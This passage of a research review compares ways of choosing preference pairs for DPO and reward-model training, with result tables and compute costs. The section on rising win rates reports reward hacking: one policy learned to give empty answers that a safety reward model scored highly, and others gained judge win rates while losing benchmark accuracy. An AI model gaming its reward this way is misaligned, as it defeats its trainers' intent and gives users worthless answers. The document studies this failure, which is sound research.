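Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to the training data for Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model. The original recipe generated answers to 271,000 prompts with strong models and had GPT-4o score them, which cost about $10,000. They replaced it with answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each treated as preferable to an answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks without any oracle queries. The preferred answers had to be roughly as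 good as the starting model's, but above that level, the quality gap between the two answers in each pair mattered most.

They also prove a simplified version for logistic regression. If one of two weak teachers is better than the other, the difference between their labels points in the right direction on average, even if each teacher's labels are misleading. The student can improve by following that difference, even if the student is already better than both teachers.

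Size pairing requires a developer to know in advance which model is better at the task. That is easy for general chat but may be hard in a specialised field, where neither model has seen much relevant data. Size pairing also provides little variety. In tests by Melikidze and colleagues, a reward model trained on answers from the same two Qwen models gained only 0.100 on RewardBench 2, far less than one trained on random pairs.

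### Repeated runs, other prompts and other losses

DRTS and DeltaUCB did about as well as full ranking when Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, so their lead in the first table is less secure than it appears. The average policy gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, each with a standard deviation of 0.006, compared with 0.111 for the single run with full ranking.

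Tuning probably explains part of the drop. Each selective rule had 12 combinations of settings, and Melikidze and colleagues kept the one that did best on the evaluation benchmarks. If all 12 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would appear about 0.01 better than it was. Random choice and full ranking had no such settings to tune.

In the repeated runs, the reward-model gains were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as in the single run with random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues tuned the rules separately for DPO and for reward modelling, which may account for some of that drop. Even so, the evidence that selection improves the reward model is much weaker than the evidence that it improves the policy.

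They repeated the policy experiment on three more sets of prompts:

| Method | UltraFeedback, 60,000 | Skywork, 80,000 | Both combined, 140,000 | Tülu 3, 272,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.101 | 0.088 | 0.107 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.114 |
| Best with worst of 30 | 0.111 | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.138 |
| Large model over small | 0.137 | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.124 |

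Full ranking beat both selective rules on the three new sets, although its lead over DRTS on the Skywork prompts was not significant. Averaged over all four sets, DRTS achieved 88% of full ranking's gain, DeltaUCB 90%, and random pairs 36%.

The choice of loss made a larger difference. Besides DPO, they tried IPO and SimPO, which replaces DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability per token and so needs no reference model. On the UltraFeedback prompts, the average gains were:

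| Method | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Best of four with a random other | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.181 |
| Best with worst of 30 | 0.111 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| Large model over small | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

Random pairs with SimPO gained more than any selective rule with DPO. DRTS's lead over random choice shrank from 0.081 with DPO to 0.015 with SimPO, which is about one standard deviation between training runs. But most of the improvement from SimPO came on AlpacaEval 2. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS with DPO gained an average of 0.083, compared with 0.057 for random pairs with SimPO.

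InfoMax with IPO reduced GSM8K accuracy from 75.8% to 0.1%, so a poor acquisition rule can severely harm the model as well as waste queries.

### Labels saved and computing time spent

With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues base their claim that one-sixth of the labels is enough on this result. Reward models improved more slowly. They needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a complete dataset collected without active selection, which saved only a third of the labels. Under IPO and SimPO, random choice came close to DRTS only with large datasets.

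The count of labels omits the cost of generating 30 answers to every prompt. Generating the answers to all the UltraFeedback prompts took about 600 GPU-hours, scoring them took another 600, and the selection loop took 32. From these figures, one can estimate what each method would cost in practice, assuming that the hours scale with the number of answers:

| Method | Prompts | Generation | AI judge | Selection | Total GPU-hours |
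|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 60,000 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| DRTS or DeltaUCB | 10,000 | 100 | 7 | 5 | 112 |
| Full ranking | 60,000 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 1,200 |

With an AI judge, selective querying would use more computing time than random choice, even with one-sixth of the prompts. If people made the comparisons at Lambert's price of $1 each, the selected pairs would cost $10,000 and the random ones $60,000. The GPU-hours would add only a few hundred dollars to either total.

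A smaller pool of models would reduce the compute needed for generation. DRTS kept about 80% of its gain with only the five largest and five smallest models.

The count also leaves out the labels used to train the public reward model. Its features already reflected many human preferences before the first query, and a developer in a new field may have no comparable model. The experiment also has no control that uses this reward model alone to pair the best and worst of the 30 answers, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the new queries and how much from information the surrogate started with.

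### One policy supplying all the candidates

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested online DPO, in which the policy generates the answers it learns from. The policies were Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each first fine-tuned on the preferred answers from its dataset. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples per task and three random seeds per setting.

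The only selective rule it tested was the two-stage method of Muldrew and colleagues, which picks the prompts with the most varied answers and then the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to GPT-5. Each judge labelled the training pairs and compared the trained policy with its starting point. The researchers also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to detect damage that the judge might miss.

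The table shows eight of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy. A policy no better than its starting point would have a win rate of 50%.

| Task | Judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, selective | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
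| Harmlessness | Beaver-7B | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| General | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| General | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| General | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.4 | −9.5 |

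Random choice had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. With GPT-5 itself as the judge, selective training did not improve Qwen2.5-7B.

A round of querying and training took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds without it. The extra 172 seconds matter when the judge is cheap, but they would be trivial if people made the comparisons. At $2 an hour for one graphics processor, they cost about ten cents, a tenth of the price of one human comparison. The selection rule also didn't produce better policies, which is a stronger argument against it than the extra time.

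### Rising win rates and empty answers

A high win rate didn't always mean a better model. With DeBERTa as judge, the Qwen3-1.7B model trained with random selection beat the model it started from 97.9% of the time on harmlessness, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. A Llama model trained with the same judge responded to a question about naphthalene by talking about an election.

The clearest case was a Gemma-2B run with Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety. In samples of 16 answers taken at several points in training, the average length fell from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500, every sampled answer was empty, while the win rate had risen above 70%. An empty answer can't be harmful, so the reward model kept rewarding shorter answers.

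Selective querying seemed to prevent some of these collapses. On harmlessness, Gemma-2B trained with random querying lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with Beaver-7B and 12.4 with DeBERTa, while the version trained with selective querying lost almost nothing with either. But each average comes from only three runs. The 9.6-point loss has a standard deviation of 15.9, which would result if one run lost 28 points and the other two lost almost nothing, so the difference may depend on a single failure.

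Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three with selection. In one of those three, Llama-3.2-3B on general instructions with DeBERTa, random choice caused no such loss. Selection may reduce the risk of collapse, but it doesn't remove it.

Weaker training could explain both the lower win rates and the fewer collapses. The rule selects pairs with large margins, and DPO gives such pairs little weight when the policy already ranks them correctly. The policy then improves less under a good judge and is less likely to exploit a bad one. Stopping random training early might give the same protection without extra computation, but *Random Is Hard to Beat* doesn't test this.

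### Why the results differ

Answers from thirty models of very different sizes vary much more in quality than repeated samples from one policy. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted DRTS to the 15 largest models, its gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the 15 smallest, it was 0.073. DRTS therefore gains little when the answers are uniformly good.

The test on restricted pools didn't include random choice, so it can't show whether selection lost its advantage or DPO learned less from any pair. Variety between models also isn't essential to that advantage, since Asghari and colleagues sampled all 16 candidates from one policy and their selective method still beat random pairs.

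**The aim of the rule** is the best-tested explanation. Melikidze and colleagues tested five selective rules using the same candidates, judge, loss and number of labels, and the gains ranged from 0.016 to 0.127. A result for one rule is therefore weak evidence about selective querying in general.

The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* also selects pairs with large gaps, but it measures the gap with the policy's implicit reward, while DRTS uses a separate surrogate. A pair can have a large gap under the surrogate when the policy hasn't yet learned which answer is better, and DPO then learns a lot from it. A large gap in the implicit reward means that the policy already strongly favors one answer. This explanation fits the results, but it is unproven because neither study tested the other's rule.

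Choosing pairs by disagreement worked for Asghari and colleagues, but InfoMax, a similar rule, did worse than random choice for Melikidze and colleagues. One important difference is that Asghari and colleagues also trained the policy on pairs ranked by the updated reward model, while Melikidze and colleagues trained it only on the labelled pairs.

Their reward-model results support this explanation. On three of the four prompt sets, InfoMax's pairs trained a better reward model than random pairs, although only two of the differences exceeded the noise threshold. The same pairs always trained a worse policy, so uncertain comparisons may be useful for learning what the oracle prefers but poor examples for DPO.

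A direct test would use the reward model trained on InfoMax's labels to rank the 30 answers, then train the policy on the best and worst. Neither study did this. The approach might not work as well as the RewardBench 2 scores suggest. When Melikidze and colleagues used a public reward model as the judge, the policies trained on its labels were much worse than those trained on Qwen 3 235B's labels, even though the reward model scored higher on that benchmark (0.839 compared with 0.744).

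Random pairs were a weak baseline in the DPO experiment with 30 models because the answers came from other models and didn't change as the policy improved. In online DPO, even random pairs reflect the policy's current mistakes. Lanchantin and colleagues found that fresh answers alone greatly improved DPO, so selection has less to add.

The SimPO results also show that a stronger baseline can shrink the benefit of selection, since only the loss changed while the candidates and judge stayed the same. But a strong baseline can't be the whole explanation, because the random pairs Asghari and colleagues used for comparison also came from fresh answers.

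These experiments isolate only the effect of the rule. Separating the other effects would require running random choice and DRTS on both kinds of candidate pool, once using the labels to train the policy directly and once using them to train a reward model.

### Equal budgets and human raters

Neither study compared selective querying with RAFT-style training using the same number of queries. The closest comparison is between DRTS and full ranking. Both methods trained on pairs, but full ranking used 15 times as many scores per prompt.

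The efficiency curves suggest that ranking all 30 answers to each prompt would do badly on an equal budget. DRTS needed 10,000 to 20,000 scores to choose labels for 5,000 to 10,000 prompts, while the same number of scores would fully rank the answers to only 333 to 667. A ranking method could use fewer candidates, such as the best and worst of four, but the only four-candidate method in the experiment paired the best with a random one of the other three.

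Both studies used AI judges or reward models throughout, and Melikidze and colleagues list support for human annotation as future work. The rules might rank differently with human raters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people repeat their choices less reliably when two answers are close. DRTS and DeltaUCB look for clear differences between answers, so their labels should be less noisy than labels for two equally strong answers.
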